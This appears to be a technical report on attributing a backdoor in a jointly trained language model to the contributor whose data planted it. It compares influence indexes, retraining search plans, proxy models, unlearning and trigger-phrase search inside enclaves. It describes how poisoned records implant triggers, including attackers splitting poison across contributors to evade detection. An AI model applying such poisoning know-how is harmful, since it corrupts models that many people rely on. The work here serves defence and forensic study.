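The table shows the main results. A batch is 487 queries for GPT2-small and 1,000 for the others. The sizes exclude the curvature matrices, except for EK-FAC, which stores only those matrices.

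| Model and training records | Method | Storage | Time per batch | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small, 233,000 | EK-FAC | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours | LDS 0.394 |
| GPT2-small, 233,000 | LoGRA | 574.9 GiB | 211 s | LDS 0.312 |
| GPT2-small, 233,000 | LoRIF, large | 511.0 GiB | 287 s | LDS 0.343 |
| GPT2-small, 233,000 | LoRIF, small | 4.1 GiB | 2.9 s | LDS 0.139 |
| OLMo-3-7B, 2.2 million | LoGRA | 1,638.6 GiB | 782 s | Tail-patch 0.55% |
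| OLMo-3-7B, 2.2 million | LoRIF, small | 80.9 GiB | 36 s | Tail-patch 0.50% |
| OLMo-3-7B, 2.2 million | LoRIF, large | 647.4 GiB | 470 s | Tail-patch 0.99% |
| Apertus-70B, 3.8 million | LoGRA | 1,815.1 GiB | 1,088 s | Tail-patch 0.18% |
| Apertus-70B, 3.8 million | LoRIF, small | 333.7 GiB | 223 s | Tail-patch 0.26% |
| Apertus-70B, 3.8 million | LoRIF, large | 1,334.7 GiB | 844 s | Tail-patch 0.39% |

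LoRIF's smaller indexes are less accurate than its larger ones. On GPT2-small, cutting storage from 511 to 4.1 GiB reduced LoRIF's LDS by more than half. On OLMo-3-7B, the 80.9 GiB LoRIF index did nearly as well as a LoGRA index twenty times its size, but only half as well as the larger LoRIF index.

Even the best LDS, 0.394, is far below 1. A more direct test gave a similar result. Li and colleagues took 1,024 training records, removed 50 of them one at a time and retrained GPT2-small after each removal, with 50 random seeds. The rank correlation between LoRIF's scores and the real effects was 0.397, compared with 0.365 for LoGRA. Scores of this quality are informative, but they would often rank two given records in the wrong order.

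The highest scores seem to be more useful than these averages suggest. For ten queries on the full training set, the team removed the 128 highest-scoring records, about one in 1,800, and retrained. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rose by about 0.9 whether the records were scored with LoRIF or LoGRA. Removing the 128 lowest-scoring records reduced it slightly. High-scoring records are less reliably relevant to the query. When Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the top record for each of 1,000 queries on OLMo-3-7B, it rated LoRIF's top record completely irrelevant in 18% of cases and LoGRA's in 32%.

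The contributors also want an explanation of one faulty model. Zhang and colleagues warn that the LDS can't evaluate attribution for a specific checkpoint. It tests predictions about newly trained models, and the faulty one may differ from them by chance. A good LDS is therefore weaker evidence in a dispute than it appears.

### Bringing an index into the enclave

No one has published timings of these indexes on protected hardware, but combining figures from two papers gives a rough estimate. The LoGRA index for OLMo-3-7B is about 1,760 GB. It would take about 176 seconds to transfer to one GPU at 10 GB/s, the speed of large encrypted transfers in one test from the Blackwell benchmark. The small LoRIF index would take about 9 seconds, and could then stay in a B200's memory beside the model, so later queries would not need to reload it.

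The disk may be the tighter limit. Li and colleagues took 782 seconds to answer a batch with the LoGRA index on an unprotected H200, or little more than 2 GB/s. On GPT2-small, loading gradients took 96% of LoGRA's time. An enclave would have to read the same index from untrusted storage, decrypt it, and check that nobody had altered it. Keeping a small index in memory avoids these steps after the first query.

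The pool in the invented case has one million records instead of 2.2 million, so the index would be smaller. At the same size per record, LoGRA would need about 800 GB and the small LoRIF index 40 GB. The records themselves take up only 2 GB.

Recomputation suits enclaves mainly because the program brings in only 2 GB of text and does the heavy work on the GPU, where protection adds little overhead. An index saves no work the first time, because building it requires the same pass over every record. It is worthwhile if the operator expects to investigate many faults in the same model. After further training, the stored gradients no longer match the model, so the program has to rebuild the index.

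Unlike recomputation, an index can still answer queries if the enclave deletes the records after training. But it is also one more thing to protect, since a stolen index could reveal something about the records it was built from.

### Recording gradients during training

Training computes the gradients that attribution needs, then discards them. Nautival's Traceprop keeps a compressed sketch of each record's gradient and gathers the curvature statistics during the original run. Contributors could approve the recording code in advance, along with the training code. The program would not need the records again if somebody later discovered a trigger.

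Traceprop lengthened LoRA fine-tuning by 2.6% on a model with 1 billion parameters and by 11.3% on one with 6.9 billion. LogIX, LoGRA's software, lengthened it by 10.7% and 27.0% when it recorded gradients in the same way. Nautival measured both on an unprotected A100 GPU, in runs of 200 steps for the smaller model.

Traceprop collects its sketches on the GPU and copies them out once at the end of the run, which suits confidential mode. However, Nautival found that the CPU rather than the GPU limited the speed of sketching on the larger model. Confidential mode slows every command from the CPU, so the overhead in an enclave could well exceed 11%.

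There is little evidence on the quality of the influence estimates. On a small transformer trained from scratch, Traceprop reached a linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.641, almost the same as LogIX's 0.639. On a pretrained model with 160 million parameters, no method's results could be distinguished from noise. Nautival attributes this to pretrained models depending very little on any single fine-tuning record. Gradient scores were also no better than simpler methods at finding planted backdoors.

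Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, record scores instead of gradients. Their method, In-Run Data Shapley, builds on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly. A record's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the groups of other records it could have joined. Working this out by retraining is hopeless for a large model, so the researchers divide the credit separately at each training step. Over one small step, the change in loss is nearly a straight line, and the simplest version of the calculation reduces to

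**value of record *i* at step *t* = −ηₜ (∇ℓᵥ · ∇ℓᵢ)**

Here ηₜ is the learning rate, ∇ℓᵥ is the gradient on a validation example chosen to represent the behaviour of interest, and ∇ℓᵢ is the gradient on the record. Both gradients use the model at that step. A negative value means the record lowered the validation loss. Adding up the values over the whole run gives the record's share of the total change in that loss.

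In tests on GPT2, this straight-line approximation was generally within 10% of the real change at each step. Wang and colleagues compute the products without building each record's gradient separately, so training runs about as fast as usual if there is enough GPU memory. The output is a single number per record, which suits an enclave.

In-Run Data Shapley is much less useful for a backdoor discovered later. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) notes that the method needs its validation data before training starts, when the trigger is still unknown. Nautival mentions that a program could replay the run from saved checkpoints, but that would lose much of the method's efficiency. The original method also assumes plain gradient descent, and *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) says that it does not extend directly to Adam. The method seems better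 suited to dividing payment among contributors based on an agreed test than to tracing an unexpected fault.

### One-bit and forward-only indexes

Two methods from 2026 shrink the index further. In one, Heo, Rosser and Kim use EK-FAC to find the directions that matter most for influence and refine the choice using actual training gradients. They then store only the sign of each coordinate, which takes one bit, and one shared scale for each set of weights. A gradient from a 32-billion-parameter model shrinks from 62.4 GB to about 116 KB.

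On GPT-2, the researchers' method at 96 KB per record outperformed every other compressed method at 1,536 KB, including their own version of LoRIF. Retraining tests on models of 1 to 32 billion parameters would have taken too much compute, so for those models they measured how closely the compressed scores reproduced EK-FAC's ranking. Their method again did best for its size, but a method that closely matches EK-FAC also reproduces its errors.

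The figure per record leaves out some large shared matrices, which take up 481 GB for the 32-billion-parameter model regardless of the number of records. By the same formula, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 240 GB for these matrices, too much for one B200, although a million compressed records would take only 58 GB. Keeping 256 coordinates per set of weights instead of 2,048 would reduce the matrices to 30 GB and the records to 8 GB, so both would fit. A variant of the method may be a better choice for an enclave because it replaces the matrices with a random transform that takes up almost no space.

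*Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (Ran, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces RISE, a method that needs no backward pass. RISE uses only the model's output layer, where the gradient for each token is the product of the model's final internal representation and its prediction error, which is the difference between the probabilities it gave and the correct token. A forward pass already provides both. RISE compresses them and also stores a version based on meaning, so that a paraphrase can match.

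For 5,000 records on OLMo-3-32B, the index was 6.2 to 41.9 MB. The program built it in about five minutes with 73 GB of GPU memory and answered a query in under a tenth of a second. At the same rate, a million records would need 1.2 to 8.4 GB. This is the easiest of the indexes to fit into an enclave, but it ignores curvature and every layer except the last. Ran and colleagues mainly tested whether it retrieved the right kind of record, not whether it predicted the effect of removing one. Its precision fell sharply in a pool of about a million documents.

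### Pretraining data

The large tests of LoRIF and the one-bit method both cover fine-tuning data. The results apply fairly directly to the invented case, which also involves fine-tuning, but much less to models whose contributors pool data for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Li and colleagues needed 68 to 72 hours to index 2.2 million records on OLMo-3-7B, and 180 to 200 hours with two GPUs to index 3.8 million on Apertus-70B. They acknowledge that the pass over the data could take a lot of computation for models that see each record only a few times in training.

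With the one-bit method, indexing a billion records for a 32-billion-parameter model would require about 116 TB of storage and nearly eight years of computation on one B200. Many GPUs could share the work, but the index would not fit in a single machine's GPU memory, so each query would have to reload it over the encrypted links.

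## Can the model be retrained without one contributor?

Counterfactual retraining directly measures the effect of removing one contributor's data, which influence scores only predict. The enclave retrains the model without that contributor's share, and the investigator checks whether the trigger still works. A group of sixteen contributors could do this with today's hardware, but it takes many training runs, and the number depends heavily on how they plan the search for the source of the trigger.

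### Why retraining is the reference

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, give the standard definition. Let F(*S*) be the model's loss on a test prompt after training on the full set of records *S*. The effect of a group of records *A* is then

**δ(*A*) = F(*S*) − F(*S* without *A*)**

Retraining the model without a contributor's records measures their combined effect. If the loss on the backdoored answer is low with those records and high without them, they caused the backdoor. Influence functions only approximate this difference in loss, and adding up their scores misses the interactions between near-identical records.

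The definition doesn't specify which model the question is about. *MAGIC* (2025) distinguishes the average behaviour of newly trained models from that of one particular model. An operator planning its next training run needs the average, but an accused contributor may care only about the model that failed. Answering the question for that model requires repeating the original run exactly, with only the contributor's records removed.

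### What the parties have to keep

Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, built a system for such exact repeats. It works only if the original run was set up for it. Adapted to the pooled case, the parties would need to keep:

- **The records**, sealed, with a hash of each contributor's share so that nobody can substitute a cleaned copy later.
- **The order**, meaning which records went into which batch.
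- **The random seeds and learning rates** for every batch.
- **The code and its environment**, including software versions and the type of GPU.
- **A checkpoint** from before the first suspect record, with the optimiser's running averages as well as the weights.

Abdullah X's system keeps a small log, made up of 32 bytes for each minibatch and a list of record identifiers. For a million records in batches of 32, the minibatch entries take about 1 MB for each pass over the data, and the list takes perhaps 8 MB. A mid-training checkpoint of a 7-billion-parameter model would take roughly 100 GB, but the hypothetical case involves only fine-tuning, so the contributors can restart from the original base model instead.

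To leave a record out, the program replaces it with a dummy that has zero weight, so every other record keeps its position, seed and learning rate. It also sums the losses in each batch instead of averaging them, because an average would give the remaining records more weight. In a test that removed a random 5% of a 2.8-billion-parameter model's training data, the result matched a separate reference run bit for bit. The invented case removes a sixteenth of the pool, or 6.25%, so the test is fairly close to it, although the test used a single GPU and a fixed software environment.

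An exact repeat on different hardware is harder. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and different chips use different orders. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) fixed the order for every operation, with some loss of speed, and trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model whose individual steps anyone can reproduce exactly on several kinds of processor. Their method would help if an investigation happened years later on newer GPUs. But it packs documents end to end into fixed windows, so deleting a document would shift all the text after it, and an investigator would still need something like Abdullah X's dummies.

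Exact repeats matter less when the question is about the average across training runs. The investigator then wants runs with different seeds, for which the records, code and base model are enough. Deng and colleagues also found that rounding and other hardware effects were small compared with the errors of the attribution methods they tested.

Retraining can expose a guilty contributor even if it refuses to cooperate. The other two families of attribution, influence estimation and matching, have to read the contributor's records, so it can block them by refusing to release its key. Retraining without that contributor needs only the other fifteen shares, so the enclave can still run the test.

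### Why one run is not enough

If an investigator retrains a model once without a contributor and it changes, they can't tell whether the removal or chance caused the change. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each training run as one draw from a distribution of possible models. The training data determine that distribution, and influence is a change in it. In a small regression example, removing one record shifted the average prediction more than removing any other, while the removal of a different record barely shifted the average but made the predictions far more variable.

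*f-INE* (Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues, 2025) turns the same idea into a statistical test. Suppose removing one record always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs and otherwise does nothing. Both have the same average effect, but a single retraining would probably miss the second. Panda and colleagues therefore ask how easily someone could tell models trained with a group of records from models trained without it. Answering this directly would take hundreds of training runs with the group and hundreds without it.

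The amount of chance variation differs a lot between tasks. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, trained models on many random subsets of their data, several times each. They compared the variance between repeats on the same subset with the variance that the choice of subset caused. The ratio, λ, was 3.43 for a small image classifier (ResNet-9), 0.39 for GPT-2 and 0.19 for BERT, another language model. If an investigator averages *R* runs per subset, noise shrinks the measured correlation between predicted and real effects to

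**true correlation / √(1 + λ/*R*)**

With one run per subset, the measured correlation would be only 48% of the true value for the image classifier and 85% for GPT-2. With five runs, these figures rise to 77% and 96%. Vary and colleagues can also estimate the noise from two runs per subset and correct for it, which reproduced the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings. This correction applies to a correlation over many subsets and doesn't reduce the noise in the result for one accused contributor.

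Gradient-based attribution results can also be unstable. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, one attribution score separated relevant from irrelevant training samples at 0.624, where 0.5 is chance. With a fresh set of samples from the same model, the result was 0.526, which was not distinguishable from chance.

Backdoors are easier to test than most behaviours because their effects tend to be strong. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments with 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 200, and an increase of 50 was already enough to produce visible gibberish. They trained every pretraining configuration with three seeds and ran five experiments for each fine-tuning setting.

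Even so, running sixteen tests creates many chances for a false accusation. Suppose a backdoor fails to form in one run out of five even when all the poison is present, which is more pessimistic than those results suggest. With one run per test, the backdoor would vanish by chance in at least one of the fifteen innocent contributors' tests 96% of the time. If the investigator accuses someone only when the backdoor vanishes in every run, that risk falls to 11% with three seeds per test and about 0.5% with five, so five is a reasonable choice.

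### Three ways to search

Suppose one training run takes 1,000 GPU-hours without protection and the enclave adds 12%, which is within the 10 to 13% overhead in the Blackwell benchmark for 16-bit training. 1,000 GPU-hours is a high estimate for this model, since a single pass over the pool takes about 28, even when the program also compresses the gradients. A run that took fewer GPU-hours would reduce all the totals in proportion.

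Leaving out each contributor in turn requires 16 tests, or 80 training runs with five seeds per test. These runs take 80,000 GPU-hours, or 89,600 in the enclave. Each test removes only a sixteenth of the data, so the new models should otherwise resemble the original. All the runs can be done in parallel if there are enough machines.

**Halving the suspects** takes only four tests. The enclave leaves out eight contributors and trains on the other eight. If the backdoor disappears, the culprit is among those left out; otherwise, it is among those kept. The enclave then puts the cleared contributors back and splits the remaining suspects again, until one is left. With five seeds, this takes 20 runs, or 22,400 GPU-hours. The tests must run in sequence, and each run takes nearly six days on eight GPUs, so four rounds would take about 23 days with five such machines.

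Halving the pool assumes that one contributor is responsible and that the backdoor survives the loss of clean data. Souly and colleagues' results support the second assumption. They trained models of 600 million and 2 billion parameters on half and on double the usual amount of text, and the same number of poisoned documents worked about equally well. The second assumption is much less safe for other defects. If a diagnostic model performs badly on elderly patients because few contributors supplied data on them, removing half the pool could make the problem worse, whichever contributors were removed.

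Computing **Shapley values** for contributors instead of records would require a model for each of 65,536 possible groups. That is too many to train, so a program would sample random orders and add the contributors one at a time. A hundred orders would take 1,500 training runs with one seed each, or 1.68 million GPU-hours. Researchers have retrained models on a large scale only when the models were small. Karchmer, Pawelczyk and Neel (2025), in *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution*, cite one project that trained three million ResNet-9 networks to attribute predictions on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

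### Two contributors with the same trigger

Suppose contributors 3 and 12 each supply 250 records with the same trigger. Removing only one of them keeps the other's 250 records in the training data. The backdoor therefore remains in all sixteen leave-one-out tests, and investigators can't identify either contributor from the results.

A halving search may end on an innocent contributor if two others, say 3 and 12, each supplied enough records to sustain the backdoor. If the enclave first leaves out contributors 1 to 8, the backdoor survives because of contributor 12. The search therefore clears contributor 3 and puts its records back, where they sustain the backdoor in every later test. The backdoor survives without contributors 9 to 12, so suspicion moves to 13 to 16, then to 15 and 16, and finally to 16. A confirming test without contributor 16 would reveal the mistake, but it would take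 another five runs, or 5,600 GPU-hours.

Poisoned data missed in a clean-up can still affect a model after retraining. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), even full retraining performed poorly when investigators had found 80% or less of the poisoned data. Schoepf and Foster report in *Potion* (2024) that retraining after an incomplete clean-up removed only about 41% of the poison's effect.

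The attackers could also split the poison. If each supplied 125 records and the backdoor needed both sets, leaving out either contributor would remove it, and leave-one-out would correctly identify both. Halving would find only one, and the confirming test would make the search seem complete while the other's 125 records stayed in the pool. It is hard to predict whether 125 records would be enough on their own, because that number lies between those that failed and those that succeeded in Souly and colleagues' pretraining tests.

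A slightly larger set of tests can detect both situations. Each contributor gets a number from 0 to 15, written as four binary digits. For each digit, one model trains on data from the contributors with a 0 in that position, and another trains on data from those with a 1. If there is one culprit, exactly one model in each pair has the backdoor, and the four results give the culprit's number. If there are two, their numbers differ in at least one digit. In the pair for that digit, both models have the backdoor if each culprit supplied enough poison alone, and neither has it if the poison works only in combination.

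This plan takes eight tests, which can all run at once. It always shows when there is a second culprit but may not identify the pair. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) uses overlapping groups in a similar way to find malicious participants in federated learning, where the server sees only each group's combined model. Changing the size, number and overlap of the groups can trade privacy against accuracy.

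| Search plan | Runs | GPU-hours in the enclave | If two contributors each supply enough poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out each in turn | 80 | 89,600 | Names nobody |
| Halve the suspects | 20 | 22,400 | May name an innocent contributor |
| Test both sides of four fixed splits | 40 | 44,800 | Reveals more than one culprit |
| Shapley values, 100 orders, one seed | 1,500 | 1,680,000 | Divides the blame between them |

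The totals exclude any extra runs on the full pool for comparison. For the invented case, I would choose the fixed splits, then retrain without whoever they identify as a final check. Halving takes less compute, but it fails too badly when its main assumption is wrong.

### Repeating less of the training

The simplest way to reduce the computation is to repeat only the stage that used the pooled data, as the sixteen contributors already do. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model many times, which shows that this is practical. But repeating only fine-tuning gives no information about poison that entered during pretraining.

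Restarting from a checkpoint before the suspect data saves much time only if the first of those data appeared late in training. In a shuffled pool, it almost always appears early. If 250 poisoned records are scattered at random through a single pass, the first will typically appear within the first 0.4% of the run. If a contributor's whole share of 62,500 records is suspect, the first will appear almost immediately. Abdullah X reaches the same conclusion and does not claim that exact deletion takes little compute.

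If the enclave instead trained on one contributor's data after another, it could restart at the beginning of each suspect's block, which would roughly halve the computation needed to leave each one out. But models tend to remember recent data better, so the order would affect the model's quality and the strength of the backdoor. Souly and colleagues resumed pretraining Pythia 6.9B, an openly documented language model, from a halfway checkpoint and planted a backdoor in it. They found that further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

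### Testing on a smaller model

Using a smaller proxy model trained on the same records would reduce the compute needed for every search plan. In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets. The losses of a 57-million-parameter model generally rose and fell with those of the largest model, which took 175 times as much compute to train. The 40-million-parameter model was a poor proxy on two of the six tests.

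Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, are more cautious. They ranked 23 ways of preparing training data, using models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters. A small change in learning rate could reverse which of two datasets looked better. But when a 125-million-parameter model was trained at a very low learning rate, its rankings had a correlation above 0.95 with those from a tuned 1-billion-parameter model.

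That remedy may not work for a backdoor, because a model trained this gently might never learn it. In Souly and colleagues' pretraining tests, however, backdoors formed at similar points in training in models of all sizes, down to 600 million parameters. A 600-million-parameter proxy needs about a twelfth of the compute of a 7-billion-parameter model, so the fixed splits would take about 3,800 GPU-hours. The investigator should first train the proxy on the full pool, because the remaining tests are pointless if it doesn't acquire the backdoor.

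### Unlearning a contributor

Approximate unlearning is meant to remove some records' effect from the finished model without fully retraining it. An investigator could unlearn each contributor's records in turn and see when the trigger stops working. If each attempt took a tenth of the original compute, sixteen attempts would use as much compute as 1.6 training runs.

Unlearning methods have performed poorly against backdoors. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods on ResNet-18, an image classifier, and a GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters. Each method could use the complete list of poisoned records and up to 10% of the training compute. No method removed every kind of poison, and none matched retraining. Their experiments with simpler models suggest that poison moves the parameters a long way, in directions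 where training on clean data barely moves them.

*MUBox* (2025) is more encouraging. Most of the methods it tested neutralised a simple backdoor in ResNet-18, but five did not, and results varied with the type of attack. The two studies used different attacks and methods, so their findings don't directly contradict each other.

Unlearning a contributor's data can't reliably show whether that contributor planted a backdoor. The backdoor may survive because the unlearning method failed, or disappear because the extra training weakened it regardless of whose data was removed. Schoepf and Foster's method removed about 94% of the poison's effect after finding only part of the poisoned data. That is an excellent result for repairing a model. The method might also expose two contributors who share a trigger, but nobody seems to have tried it for that purpose.

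### Imitating the missing runs

STRIDE, the method of Dagli and colleagues, imitates retraining by adjusting a model's outputs:

1. It assigns the training records to many random, overlapping subsets.
2. For each subset, it learns a small correction to the finished model's outputs. The correction should improve predictions on that subset while leaving unrelated text alone.
3. It applies every correction to the query and records how the loss changes.
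4. It looks for a small set of records whose individual effects, added together, explain all the changes.

STRIDE keeps the original model frozen and never trains a full model on any subset, though Dagli and colleagues did retrain on 256 subsets to check its results. On pretrained models of 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, its linear datamodeling score (LDS) was 0.16 to 0.18, compared with 0.11 to 0.13 for LoGRA. For the 1.38-billion-parameter model, STRIDE took 9.9 hours and used 8.4 GB of GPU memory, which would fit easily into an enclave. The examples from models with 7 and 32 billion parameters illustrate what STRIDE retrieves but do not measure its accuracy.

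STRIDE's scores are better than its competitors' but still low, and they depend on the assumption that contributors' effects add up, which is false when two contributors have the same trigger. With sixteen contributors, the program could treat each contributor's share as a subset and skip the last step. This might work better, but it also needs testing.

Panda and colleagues' f-INE replaces hundreds of retrainings with measurements from a single run. At each step, it compares how strongly batches with and without the suspect records push the model towards the behaviour. On Llama-3.1-8B, it found poisoned fine-tuning samples that changed the opinions in the model's output. The contributors would have to repeat the training once, because nobody knew the trigger during the original run, but that one run might be enough to assess all sixteen contributors.

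### Frontier pretraining

For the largest models, even one complete retraining is usually too expensive. Narrowing sixteen suspected contributors to one by repeated halving takes four rounds, or twenty retrainings if each round uses five seeds. Karchmer and colleagues note that retraining-based attribution has not scaled to large models. Souly and colleagues pretrained 72 models from scratch, but the largest had 13 billion parameters, and they were testing attacks rather than tracing them.

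| Substitute | Largest model tested | Prospects for frontier pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating only fine-tuning | 8 billion (Souly and colleagues) | Affordable, but cannot test pretraining data |
| Exact replay from a checkpoint | 2.8 billion (Abdullah X) | Out of reach if the data were shuffled |
| Smaller proxy models | 1 billion (Wang and colleagues) | Affordable, but untested for tracing backdoors |
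| Approximate unlearning | 355 million (Pawelczyk and colleagues) | Expensive at 10% of a run per suspect, and unreliable |
| STRIDE | 1.38 billion with measured accuracy (Dagli and colleagues) | Possibly affordable, but accuracy unknown |
| f-INE | 8 billion, fine-tuning only (Panda and colleagues) | Out of reach if it needs another full run |

Proxies look like the best option for a frontier developer, because the number of poisoned documents needed seems to depend little on model size. But a proxy can reproduce only behaviour that a small model can learn. A trigger that produces gibberish should transfer well, whereas one that makes a model insert a subtle flaw into a long program may not work in a small model at all.

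## Can a trigger be matched to the records that carry it?

Once somebody knows the trigger phrase, the obvious next step is to search the pooled records for it. In the invented case, an enclave could do this in seconds without a GPU, whereas influence estimation takes hours and retraining days. But a match shows only that a record resembles the trigger, and some attacks leave no matching records.

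### How CalTrain links records to contributors

CalTrain, which Gu and colleagues built for image classifiers, was an early system for this kind of matching inside enclaves. After training, it loads the whole finished model into a second SGX enclave and passes every training image through it once. For each image, it stores four items:

- **A fingerprint**, which is the list of numbers that the image produces in the model's penultimate layer, just before the model turns them into class probabilities.
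- **The label**, or the class that the image had in training.
- **The source**, meaning the contributor that supplied it.
- **A hash** of the image.

The source recorded for each image is fairly reliable because each contributor encrypts its images with its own key. The enclave discards any image that fails an integrity check under that key, so an outsider can't add records in a contributor's name without stealing that contributor's key.

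A user who notices a wrong prediction runs the same input through the model and sends the resulting fingerprint and predicted class to CalTrain's database. The database measures the straight-line distance from this fingerprint to every stored fingerprint in that class and returns the nearest ones with their sources. Searching a single class works for ordinary backdoors because the attacker labels the poisoned images with the class they want the model to predict.

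The named contributors must then hand over the original images, but only the few that are suspicious. The investigator hashes each one and compares it with the stored hash, so a contributor cannot substitute a clean image. However, Gu and colleagues assume that contributors will cooperate, and the hash is useless if a contributor refuses or has deleted the file. In the invented case, a sealed copy would still exist, and an agreed program could inspect it inside an enclave if the contributor released the key.

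### What the CalTrain experiments found

Gu and colleagues measured the slowdown on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network. Training took 6% longer with two of the network's convolutional layers inside the enclave, and 22% longer with all ten. Their leakage test indicated that the first four layers should be protected, which added 8.1% to training time. Accuracy matched that of unprotected training. These figures cover training but not fingerprinting or queries, and they come from a machine with a desktop Intel processor and no GPU listed. The researchers also skipped attestation in the prototype because of a licensing problem, and assumed that it had succeeded.

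For the backdoor experiment, the researchers obtained a face-recognition model that another team had already backdoored. The trigger was a small stamp in the bottom right corner of a photo, which made the model identify anyone as the actor A.J. Buckley. Gu and colleagues fingerprinted the poisoned photos together with Buckley's original training photos, and looked up the nine nearest neighbours of each stamped test photo. The paper shows three of these queries:

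- **Ridley Scott.** All nine neighbours were poisoned photos.
- **Eleanor Tomlinson.** Most neighbours were poisoned, but three were ordinary photos of women that someone had mislabelled as Buckley.
- **A.J. Buckley himself.** All nine neighbours were clean photos of Buckley.

In a two-dimensional plot of the fingerprints, the stamped test photos also generally overlapped with the poisoned training photos, and both differed from the normal ones. This is encouraging, but the paper gives no overall precision or recall, so we can't tell how often a query would lead to the wrong records. The plot and queries also concern individual photos, and don't measure how often CalTrain would name the right contributor.

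The researchers checked Buckley's 1,000 training images by hand and found that 49.7% were correct, 24.3% were clearly mislabelled and the rest were no longer available. They concluded that poisoned and mislabelled photos had both contributed to the error on Tomlinson's photo, but they didn't retrain the model without either group. About a third of the available photos were mislabelled, so the three mislabelled neighbours could simply reflect how common such photos were.

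The Buckley query shows more clearly why the records most similar to a query aren't necessarily the ones that caused the model's behaviour. The photo carried the trigger, but the search returned only clean records because the model represented his face much as it had before. The model's answer was correct, so no user would have reported it. An investigator should therefore choose inputs on which the trigger clearly changes the model's behaviour.

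CalTrain would also reveal more than the sixteen contributors want. Contributors disclose their labels to the training server, and in a hospital's dataset a label may be a diagnosis. The later layers also train outside the enclave, because earlier SGX hardware required it. A confidential virtual machine with a protected GPU would solve both problems, since all the layers could train inside it and it could hold the labels together with the records.

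### Searching text for a phrase

A language model has no small set of classes to narrow the search, but text is easy to search directly. The million records in the hypothetical case contain about 500 million tokens, or 2 GB of text. A program scanning 1 GB per second would find every copy of the trigger in two seconds. The search needs only the CPU and main memory, so it avoids the slow encrypted link to the GPU.

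An index makes repeated searches faster. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, used a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in the alphabetical order of what follows it. For the text "the cat saw the dog", the order is:

1. cat saw the dog
2. dog
3. saw the dog
4. the cat saw the dog
5. the dog

Both occurrences of "the" are now next to each other. A program can find the first and last match by repeatedly halving the list, then work out the count from their positions. For 500 million tokens, each search takes about 29 steps.

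The infini-gram index takes 7 bytes per token, two for the token and five for its place in the sorted list, so the invented pool would need 3.5 GB. The index counted a phrase in less than 20 milliseconds on average in a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens. Infini-gram searches tokens, so it can miss a phrase when the surrounding spaces or punctuation change how the phrase splits into tokens.

*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead indexes the raw bytes of the text with an FM-index, a compressed structure common in genetics. The index keeps only every 32nd entry of the suffix array and a compressed rearrangement of the text, from which a program can work out the missing entries. It is 44% of the size of the text, or about 0.9 GB here. Counting a short phrase took up to 0.4 seconds in collections of up to 17 TB.

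Building this index should also be easy. Xu and colleagues indexed 8.7 GB of text in 324 seconds using at most 24 GB of memory, so 2 GB might take about 75 seconds. But a program can reconstruct the original text from the index, so the contributors would have to protect the index as carefully as the records.

Exact search also suits designs such as Citadel++, in which each contributor has a separate enclave. Xu and colleagues divide large collections into parts, search each part independently and add up the counts, which gives the same result as searching one large index. In the same way, sixteen enclaves could each search one contributor's records and return a count. No enclave would need access to another contributor's text, whereas a nearest-neighbour search has to compare distances across all contributors.

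### Searching for a near match

An investigator may know the trigger only approximately. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) presents a search that accepts similar words, extra words and missing words. It works through the phrase one word at a time to avoid listing every possible variant, since the number of variants grows exponentially with the phrase's length. For "olympics gold medal", it first finds words similar to "olympics" and discards those that never occur in the collection. It then extends the remaining words with words similar to "gold", discards the combinations that never occur, and repeats the process for "medal".

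SoftMatcha 2 compares words by their embeddings. If *cᵢ* is the similarity between the *i*-th word of the phrase and the word that replaces it, the similarity of the whole phrase is

**1 − log_β(1 + Σᵢ(β^(1−cᵢ) − 1))**

with β set to 10,000. The least similar word has most of the effect. "Gold" and "bronze" have a similarity of 0.63, and "medal" and "medals" 0.85, so "gold medal" and "bronze medals" score 0.62. An added or missing word lowers the score further, but common words such as "the" lower it only slightly.

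On 1.4 trillion tokens, 95% of these searches took less than 0.28 seconds. The index was 21.6 TB, or about 16 bytes per token, so the invented pool would need around 8 GB. SoftMatcha 2 should help most when the trigger is made of ordinary words. An invented string of characters has no meaningful embedding, so a tool that allows a few wrong letters would work better. Yoneda and colleagues consider agrep, an older program of this kind, too slow for a trillion tokens, but it should be fast enough for 2 GB.

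### Searching by meaning or by the model's representations

CalTrain's fingerprints have a direct counterpart in language models. A program can pass each record through the model, save the internal representation from a late layer, and look for records whose representations are close to that of the prompt that made the model misbehave. It could also compare embeddings from a separate, smaller model. Either way, the investigator needs only that prompt and doesn't have to know which part of it is the trigger.

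*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) compared these methods with gradient search on Pythia-1B, a language model with 1 billion parameters. In one test, each method had to find 66 toxic records in a pool of 10,000. The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 if a method ranks every toxic record above the rest and about 0.007 if it ranks the records at random. In another, each method had to find the records that expressed a particular false fact, and the last column gives the share of those records that it returned in its top 50 results.

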